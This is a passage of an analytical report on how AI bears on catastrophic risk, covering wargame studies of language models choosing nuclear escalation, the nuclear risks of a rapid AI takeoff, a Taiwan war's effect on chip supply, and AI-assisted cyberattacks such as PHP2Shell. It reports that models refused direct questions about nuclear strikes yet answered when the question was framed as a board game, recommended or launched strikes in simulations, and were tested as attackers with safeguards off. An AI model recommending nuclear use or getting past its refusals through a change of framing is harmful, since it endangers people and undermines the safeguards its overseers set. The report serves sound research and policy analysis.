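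No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. This happened 45 times, in about 7% of choices. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate. A simpler explanation is the game's scoring, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A state that concedes while its rival presses on loses territory, and the rules don't reward both sides for avoiding a war. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev both gave something up to end the Cuban missile crisis, and both were better off for it.

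### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, researchers at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tests models with single multiple-choice questions instead of having them play each other. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear power has to decide how far to escalate. The rest cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country does.

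The researchers expanded the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which real country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers did not designate any answer as correct. The main score is the share of answers that recommend either nuclear option, with every scenario weighted equally.

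That share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%.

The nuclear share depended more on which country the models advised than on the added pressure. Across all models, it averaged 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since a few states openly threaten early nuclear use. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic strike raised the share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the others.

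The answers were also unstable. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers asking the same question could therefore get quite different advice. Asking several times would at least expose the disagreement. But consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious ones, and this caveat applies to Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios.

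### Do the two studies agree?

Both studies found that models threaten nuclear attack much more readily than they carry it out, at least at the highest levels of escalation. Part of the apparent gap between their rates of any nuclear use arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions per game. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, about 47% of games would include it at least once.

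This explains perhaps half of the difference. The decisions in a game aren't independent either, because one side's threat gives the other a reason to escalate. The rest of the difference probably comes from the prompts and scoring, and possibly from the versions of Claude and Gemini, which differed between the studies. Both studies and a third experiment used GPT-5.2, so its results show how much the setup matters.

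| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached it in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, English prompts | Launched in all 90 runs |

The last row comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which describes a board game where only one side has nuclear weapons. Launching them always wins, the victim can't retaliate, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Launching is therefore the best move, so GPT-5.2's perfect record is weak evidence of what it would advise a real government.

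In Touchent's runs, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched 40% of the time with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English-prompt rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead produced a rate of 37%. If such a small change to the instructions can more than double the launch rate, the rate from any single prompt is a poor estimate of what the model would do elsewhere.

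League and Dawson (2026) expected the AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* to escalate, partly because of Payne's results. In their first game, a border crisis between two nuclear powers, the players made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The other experiments don't support the claim that military AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation, though War on the Rocks observed that some commentators have taken Payne's study as proof of it.

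### From a game to a real crisis

The decisions in these exercises had no real consequences, and a model that takes one for a game may play to win, as people do. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. Game settings may therefore make models somewhat less cautious than they would be in a real conversation. But a government could also remove that caution by ordering a military version that doesn't refuse.

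In an earlier experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Most still escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the view that models escalate only because they recognize the scenario as a game, but a model may not treat such a statement as true.

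Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers. People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be kept limited. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a US–China wargame without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

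No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but comparing that record with Payne's 95% would be unfair to the models, because real leaders feared for their own lives and families and could look for a compromise. Payne also points out that the record may partly reflect luck. A useful test would give human experts the same prompts, scoring and deadlines. If they also used nuclear weapons in most games, the game's design would be the main cause of the models' results.

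### What "human control" covers

No state is publicly known to have given a language model a role in launch decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have declared, in varying terms, that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The other two countries with nuclear weapons, Israel and North Korea, have not.

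These commitments wouldn't have prevented the 1967 scare, in which humans made every decision. The danger came from what they believed about the radars. An AI system that labels a signal as jamming, or lists the options for a president, can affect the outcome without authority to launch. Payne expects AI to be used for this kind of work, such as choosing targets and judging how an enemy will respond. The American military reportedly used Claude to sort and analyze intelligence during the war with Iran, so using AI for nuclear warning may not be a large step.

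Governments could extend their promises about launch to cover warning too. They might require, for instance, that at least one source confirming an attack use no AI, or that every AI assessment include a list of the natural causes ruled out. Following such a rule would use up some of the few minutes available in a real attack, and outsiders would find compliance very hard to verify.

### Could rapid AI progress itself lead to nuclear war?

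AI can affect nuclear risk without advising anyone. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that the risk will rise during an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster than usual. The argument builds on work by the political scientist James Fearon. War is wasteful, so there should always be a deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Rational states may still fail to reach it if they can't trust each other's promises or can't tell how strong the other side is.

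The problem of promises gets worse when power is shifting. Suppose two states are bargaining over something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each of them. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 30 to each of them, and both would prefer an equal split. But one state leads in AI and will soon have a 95% chance of winning. War will then be worth 75 to the leader, which will have no reason to leave its rival more than 25. The rival does better by attacking now, which gives it an expected 30. The leader would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it has that strength, nobody can make it keep the promise.

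Faster progress probably also gives each state more secrets about its own technology. A state with a secret advantage can't reveal it in negotiations without helping its rival to counter it, so the rival may refuse a deal that it would accept if it knew. A state may also start a war because it wrongly believes that its rival is about to pull ahead. Even where a peaceful arrangement exists, leaders under stress may not find it in time.

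Cotton-Barratt also considers a very rough starting assumption that a takeoff is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even though the two outcomes are equally likely, their average is about five times today's risk.

The argument holds only if AI progress is fast enough for one state to outmatch the rest, the others notice before it is too late, nothing can make the leader's promises binding, and the rival considers defeat by AI at least as bad as a nuclear war. The last premise is the hardest to accept. In the example, if each side loses 200 from war instead of 20, attacking now is worth −150 to the rival, which would do better to give up everything. A preventive war makes sense only if the rival regards submission as almost as bad as annihilation, or if AI makes it possible to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them.

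The strongest reply is that AI probably won't let a state disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough weapons to do terrible damage to the United States. An arsenal of 400 warheads would have 20 left. Most leaders would want complete certainty, which AI can't give them. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even after an attack has disabled their command networks. The United States didn't use its nuclear weapons to conquer the world when it was the only country that had them. A state that expects its own weapons to keep working has less reason to panic about a rival's lead in AI.

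In her summary of the conversation, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, notes one important exception, which is that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous windows of vulnerability before other states have adapted. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that such a window may be narrow. If progress is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, but if it is too fast, the rival may not notice until it is too late to attack. Takeoff over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

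The reply is convincing about what AI can do to a large nuclear arsenal, but less convincing about what frightened leaders will believe it can do. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks its weapons are about to become useless. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends helping leaders understand the situation and agreeing early on how to share AI's power. AI might help by inspecting weapons without revealing other secrets or serving as a neutral judge of treaties, but Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before governments trust such tools. A lasting slowdown in AI would help, but a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive.

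A nuclear war might in turn make AI more dangerous. Cotton-Barratt expects that such a war would leave most people alive and most technology intact, and that the surviving powers would be more fearful, more hostile and in a greater hurry to build powerful AI.

Fear of a rival's AI program would also change how officers interpret an ambiguous signal. In the radar example, the Sun was 27 times as likely as an attack to have caused the failure, because the chance of an attack on any given day was put at only one in 100,000. If a tense race for AI led officers to raise that estimate to one in 1,000, they would judge an attack nearly four times as likely as the Sun to have caused the same failure of all three radars.

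## A war over Taiwan: would it slow AI or speed it up?

The war in the Gulf threatened supplies of the gas and helium that Taiwan's chip factories need. A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories themselves or cut them off for years. Such a war is the clearest case of a catastrophe that might lower AI risk, because developers would struggle to get the chips they need to train and run their models. But it could also lead governments to spend heavily on AI, keep the work secret and rush it.

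In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 75% of the revenue of pure-play foundries, which only make chips for other companies, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). That share includes revenue from factories abroad, such as the one in Arizona, but most of TSMC's advanced production is still in Taiwan. Demand for advanced AI chips already exceeds supply, so other manufacturers have little spare capacity.

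China probably couldn't capture Taiwan's chip industry in working order. The factories rely on imported machines and on foreign technicians who would leave, and many local engineers might refuse to work for an occupier. Manufacturers elsewhere would suffer too, because they buy materials from Taiwan. Estimates of the recovery time differ widely. In an optimistic one, other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In a pessimistic one from 2022, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The pessimistic estimate looks too gloomy now that TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, but a new factory still takes years to build and longer to run well.

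### Forecasts of an invasion or blockade

American officials have long focused on 2027 because President Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by then. They now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to an October 1 Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials think China may increasingly consider force from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term. They spoke anonymously and gave no probabilities.

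The DPP has just made large gains in local elections but failed to unseat incumbents from the rival Kuomintang in key cities (Ha 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*). Local results are a poor guide to a presidential vote, since the DPP did badly in the 2022 local elections but won the presidency in 2024. Ningrong Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that many observers overstate the likelihood of war.

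Around the end of 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. If the officials are right, the 22% figure is now too high. A blockade probably wouldn't count as an invasion in these questions, and it would need less preparation. It might leave the factories intact, so its effect on AI would depend mostly on how long it lasted.

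A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, while neither China nor the United States takes the technology very seriously. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone worried about advanced AI. Most AI forecasts that include such a war have it start because of AI, for example when China tries to stop the United States from pulling ahead. Forecasters who ignore the possibility of an earlier, unrelated war will tend to expect dangerous AI systems too early.

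That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. By the end of November 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies and a British prime minister were publicly proposing limits on AI. If a war starts in 2028 or later, both governments will probably understand what the chips are for, and AI may be one of the things they fight over.

### What developers could do with the chips they have

A war would stop most new chips from arriving, but installed chips would keep working. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, it is now about 60 million.

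Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods for building and training models) has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them could finish such a training run in a month. The world's whole stock of AI chips could do it in about 70 minutes. Even if chip production stopped completely, developers could therefore still train many more models of this size.

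As backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this is bad news for plans to slow AI by limiting computing power. A war over Taiwan would be an unplanned limit of the same kind. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Developers also need chips to test ideas and serve customers, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

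AI methods may also start to improve faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### A worked example

A simple model shows how these effects combine. It assumes the following:

- When the war starts, the world has AI chips equal to 60 million H100s. In peacetime this stock would triple every year.
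- The war cuts deliveries by 90%, from 40 million a year to 4 million. No installed chips wear out.
- In peacetime, better methods make each chip six times as effective every year. Together with the new chips, this multiplies AI's effective computing power by 18 a year, which counts as one year of peacetime progress.

The sixfold figure is an assumption, chosen so that methods contribute more than chips, as Kaplan says they have.

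In the first year of the war, the stock of chips grows by only 7%. If methods keep improving as fast as before, effective computing power still rises by a factor of 6.4, compared with 18 without the war. Because growth compounds, progress is better measured by the logarithms of these factors, and log 6.4 / log 18 is about 0.64. The war therefore removes only about a third of the year's progress, even though it removes nearly all the new chips.

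However, researchers need chips to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In the second year of the war, developers have on average about 21% of the chips they would have had in peacetime. If their labor is unchanged, methods improve at about half the peacetime rate (0.21^0.45 ≈ 0.50). By the third year, they improve at 31% of the peacetime rate.

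A government could partly make up for this by reassigning existing chips to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest served purposes such as recommending videos and running smaller companies' models. The last row of the table assumes that the number of chips frontier developers have doubles on the day the war starts.

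| Assumption about the war | Peacetime years of progress after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve as fast as in peacetime | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Fewer chips also slow down research | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Fewer chips slow down research, but frontier developers get twice as many existing chips | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

If dangerous systems are one year of peacetime progress away when the war starts, the war delays them by about seven months in the first row, 20 months in the second and less than two months in the third. If they are several years away, the delay is much longer, because the gap in chips widens every year.

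Some of the assumptions exaggerate the delay. The stock can't triple every year for long, since AI companies and their suppliers already spend close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years frontier developers will have few chips left to take over from others. If growth would have slowed anyway, the war would delay progress less.

Other factors suggest the estimated delay is too short. AI agents that do research also run on chips, so a shortage would reduce research labor as well as experiments. A war would probably cause a deep recession, and investors might stop funding AI. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, which need many chips. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this last effect would only slightly slow a runaway acceleration driven by software.

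The most important assumption may be that installed chips survive. Iran's drones damaged three data centers in two days, and China and the United States could do far more damage to each other's data centers with missiles or sabotage. If a war destroyed half of the world's AI chips, redirecting the rest would bring much less advantage.

### Who would be ahead

The balance between the United States and China in AI may affect safety as much as the overall pace of development does. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. China has much less. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

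The United States and China would both lose Taiwanese chips, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. A war might therefore preserve the American lead in AI at first. Over time, the lead would depend on which country expanded its chip factories faster. Chinese factories would probably survive unless the United States bombed them, which could start a wider war.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 post with a computer simulation, reaches a gloomier conclusion for the United States. The simulation follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. Its starting figures come from the AI 2027 scenario, whose supplement *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates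 that it has actually grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

OpenBrain starts with nine times as much computing power as DeepCent. An invasion cuts its supply of new chips by a factor of up to 18, but the government gives it its rivals' chips, which multiplies its stock by 2.5. DeepCent also absorbs its rivals and otherwise grows fivefold a year. The simulation has two versions, because nobody knows how much progress depends on chips:

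- If progress is proportional to computing power, an invasion in November 2026 lets DeepCent draw level in total progress 41 months after May 2025. An invasion in March 2026 brings this forward to 37 months.
- If progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, OpenBrain stays ahead unless China steals one of its models. After a theft, its lead shrinks to eight months with the later invasion and three with the earlier one.

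According to the post, this lead matters because a developer that is well ahead has time to stop and fix a model that turns out to have dangerous goals. If the lead disappears, both sides may keep racing with models they don't trust.

Both invasion dates have passed without a war, but the structure of the simulation is still useful. A serious flaw is that the code cuts only OpenBrain's chip supply, although in the text an invasion forces both countries to rely on their own chips. In the first version, with the later invasion, DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain in computing power after about 13 months of war. If DeepCent's deliveries also fell by a factor of 18, this would take more than four years. China's real loss would probably be between no loss and an 18-fold cut, since it makes more than an eighteenth of the chips it uses but still depends partly on foreign ones.

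China could also gain without destroying anything. It might blockade Taiwan and offer to lift the blockade if the United States loosens its export controls. American leaders might accept if they wanted to avoid a war and thought of AI chips mainly as a product to sell. AI progress would then slow little or not at all, and China would be closer to the lead.

### When a delay lowers the risk

A delay lowers AI risk only if people use the time to make AI safer and the developers who end up leading are at least as careful as those who would have led in peacetime. A war makes both conditions harder to meet.

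Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a deliberate delay. They roughly estimate that limiting companies' research on more capable AI to 15% of their computing power from January 2027 would postpone an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to put more lasting rules in place.

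A war might delay AI by about as long, but their plan also changes how the chips are used. In their illustration, safety research and similar work grows from 4% of a company's computing power to 11%, a shift that a war would not cause. A company short of chips, with an army and paying customers both asking for more, might well cut its safety research first. The United States and China would also be least able to agree on lasting rules while fighting each other, though a frightening AI incident might change that.

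The race could speed up again after the war. In the second row of the table, three years of research make each chip almost 18 times as effective, though few new chips arrive. Once factories reopened, developers could apply the improved methods to a large supply of new chips, and capabilities might rise faster than they ever did in peacetime. Cotton-Barratt has a similar concern about temporary pauses. After extra years of working with weaker models, safety researchers might have only months with the much stronger ones that followed.

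If dangerous AI systems are many years away, a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories might still lower AI risk somewhat. If those systems are only a year or two away, the war could delay them only briefly, and the added haste and secrecy would probably outweigh the benefit of the delay. Either way, two nuclear powers would be fighting, and the war could kill a great many people.

### Nuclear war and wider collapse

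A large nuclear war would do far more to stop AI development than a chip shortage would. It could destroy power grids and data centers and kill many of the people who build AI, and the survivors would need food and medicine first. Nobody would choose such a war as a safety measure, but the possibility of one lowers the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, because AI can't cause a catastrophe if the war has already prevented people from building it.

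If most people and most technology survived, as Cotton-Barratt expects, the interruption might not last. A deeper collapse would take longer to reverse, because advanced chips depend on specialized suppliers in many countries and installed chips would gradually fail without spare parts. But published methods and copies of trained models could survive much longer. A recovering society that found them could skip much of the original research and might reach dangerous AI with fewer years to prepare than we have had.

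## AI-enabled cyberattack during another emergency

An attacker could make a war or a storm more harmful by using AI to break into power companies or hospitals while the people who defend and repair them are busy. The closest documented case seems to be an attack on Poland's energy system during freezing weather in December 2025, in which AI probably played only a small part. There is much more evidence about AI finding and exploiting software flaws outside emergencies.

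### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on someone else's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives their history. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody found a way to exploit it. The small security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair that wouldn't cause other problems. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

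AI-assisted audits made the problem urgent. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on July 30, 2026, under an OpenAI program, and reported a way to exploit the flaw 12 days later. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it on August 24. If several groups of defenders could make these discoveries within a month, attackers with similar tools might too. However, at least two of the groups were connected to the same program, which makes the timing weaker evidence.

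The developers planned to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before telling the public. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Daniel Scherzer submitted the changes at 6:30 the next morning, a day ahead of schedule and after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Some European governments took servers offline. People lost services because of these precautions, whether or not anyone attacked those sites.

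### What exploitation followed

The first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws came on October 17, four days before the fixes, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Somebody had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. By October 26, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread success.

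Evidence of successful attacks is thinner. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 commands that attackers managed to run on decoy servers on October 24. Karimi warned that the decoys' settings favored the attackers (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). On October 26, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are exploiting, but it did not name any victims.

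The most serious claim is that a suspected China-linked attacker took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three on a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes this finding to the Israeli security company Dream. Dream found an AI coding tool installed on the attacker's machines and thought the style of nearly 40 scripts was a sign of AI use. This suggests that AI helped with the attack, but a skilled team might have managed without it.

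The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that another security group, Unit 42, retracted its claim that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government agency. Unit 42 did not retract its observation that the intruder seemed to be using an AI agent, which reached login credentials within two hours.

In an October 30 review, *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) concluded that early coordination had probably prevented many break-ins, but also that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit. In a December 3 postmortem, Irei still asks whether October was an emergency or an overreaction. The absence of mass attacks can't settle this by itself, because it would be the same whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. The chief executive of the security firm Trail of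 Bits says the firm has an unreleased attack that works on ordinary server configurations. If so, the danger was real, and avoiding mass attacks depended partly on who found a working attack first.

A researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in the website software WordPress with substantial help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. Attackers were using the flaw less than two days after the fix came out.

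In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### A test without defenders

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Working unaided, the two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

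The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and no defenders were working against them. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, so an attacker would have to get around them, steal a model or use a weaker one that anyone can download. The result shows that the models have the skill, but it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed against a company that defends itself.

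An emergency could make the test's lack of defenders somewhat more realistic. An ice storm, for example, might keep a utility's security staff at home or busy restoring ordinary computer systems. The utility's network would still have automatic monitoring, though, and the test doesn't show that the models could operate a power station's equipment once inside. A second test, with a full team of defenders in some runs and half a team in others, would show how much an emergency helps the attacker.

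### Attacks timed with wars and cold weather

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers disabled modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), and the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept generating power. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had mainly relied on landlines, which limited the disruption.

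In October 2022, hackers caused a power cut in Ukraine during a wave of Russian missile strikes. Mandiant's *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023) suggests that they may have had the attack ready up to three weeks earlier and waited for the right moment. Nobody has published how many people lost power because of the attack. The extra harm would be hard to measure because missiles were hitting the same grid.

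The Polish attack came on December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. Hackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that the farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity, and the heat stayed on. It suspected that the attackers had used a language model to help write the destructive program used against the manufacturer. Losing heat in that weather would have been dangerous, but the attackers may not have chosen the date for that reason.

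The measured effects of these attacks were modest, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic predictions. But these are only three cases, and the attackers mostly seem to have worked without AI.

### Why the same attack can do more harm

Such attacks may compound a disaster because responding to both takes the same people, equipment and attention. A repair crew can't be in two places, a company can install a spare part only once, and a manager dealing with a flood has less time to read a security warning. People who check software flaws are scarce even in a normal week. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who personally try to reproduce every report. Between July 1 and mid-October, they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible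 to reproduce. Like Waymo's remote staff, such a team can face many demands at once.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect might be. A storm cuts power to 90,000 customers and causes damage that takes 900 crew-hours to repair. A utility with 30 crews finishes in 30 hours, restoring customers at a steady rate. A cyberattack cuts off another 30,000 customers at 30 substations, each of which needs one crew for two hours.

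| Attack | Extra customer-hours without power |
|---|---|
| On a normal day | 60,000 |
| During the storm, if crews repair the attack's damage first | 240,000 |
| During the storm, if crews repair it last | 960,000 |
| During the storm, cutting off nobody but making storm repairs take 20% longer | 270,000 |

The same attack does four to 16 times as much harm during the storm, depending on how well the utility sets its priorities. In the last row, the attack disconnects no one but still does more harm than an attack that disconnects 30,000 people and that the utility responds to well. An attack that interferes with communications, as the one in Poland did, could therefore matter even if it doesn't cut anyone's power.

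Most of the harm comes from the attacker's ability to choose when to strike. If the utility is under this much strain for 30 days a year, as in the solar storm example, an attack on a random day causes about 75,000 customer-hours of harm on average, provided crews always repair its damage first. An attacker who can choose the day causes 240,000 customer-hours.

A government planning a war knows the date in advance and can prepare a cyberattack to match. Storms give only a few days' notice, so until now an attacker has usually had to break in beforehand and wait, risking discovery. If AI cuts preparation from months to days, an attacker could start preparing when the forecast comes out. This may be AI's most important effect on this kind of disaster, but none of the documented attacks tests it.

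Emergencies also help defenders in some ways. Staff are already on duty, generators have fuel, and people have recently practiced working by hand. An attacker may gain little by adding to damage that missiles or ice will do anyway. The multipliers in the example are therefore closer to upper estimates than to a forecast.

### AI on the defenders' side

In the PHP case, AI helped find the flaw before most attackers could use it, and the developers fixed it. Other software companies are using AI to find and fix flaws on a large scale. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

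Many flaws stay unfixed for much longer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may be recent, minor or already fixed without anyone updating the list. But about 4% is a low share, and if somebody steals the reports, attackers could use the flaws that are still unfixed.

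The PHP team also uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that even reports of harmless bugs take maintainers' time, though fixing the bugs prevents later reports about them.

A more lasting defense is to prove that a whole class of errors can't occur. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic's account, compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Both PHP flaws involved memory-handling errors, a kind that some of these proofs rule out. However, PHP is far more complicated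 than a typical library, and a proof covers only the stated property, so it can't stop someone from using a stolen password.

Proofs have a particular advantage in an emergency. They need no staff on the day of the storm, whereas a new patch does.

### Whether attack or defense gains more

The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400. The number of victims may not have doubled, since some flaws affect far more computers than others.

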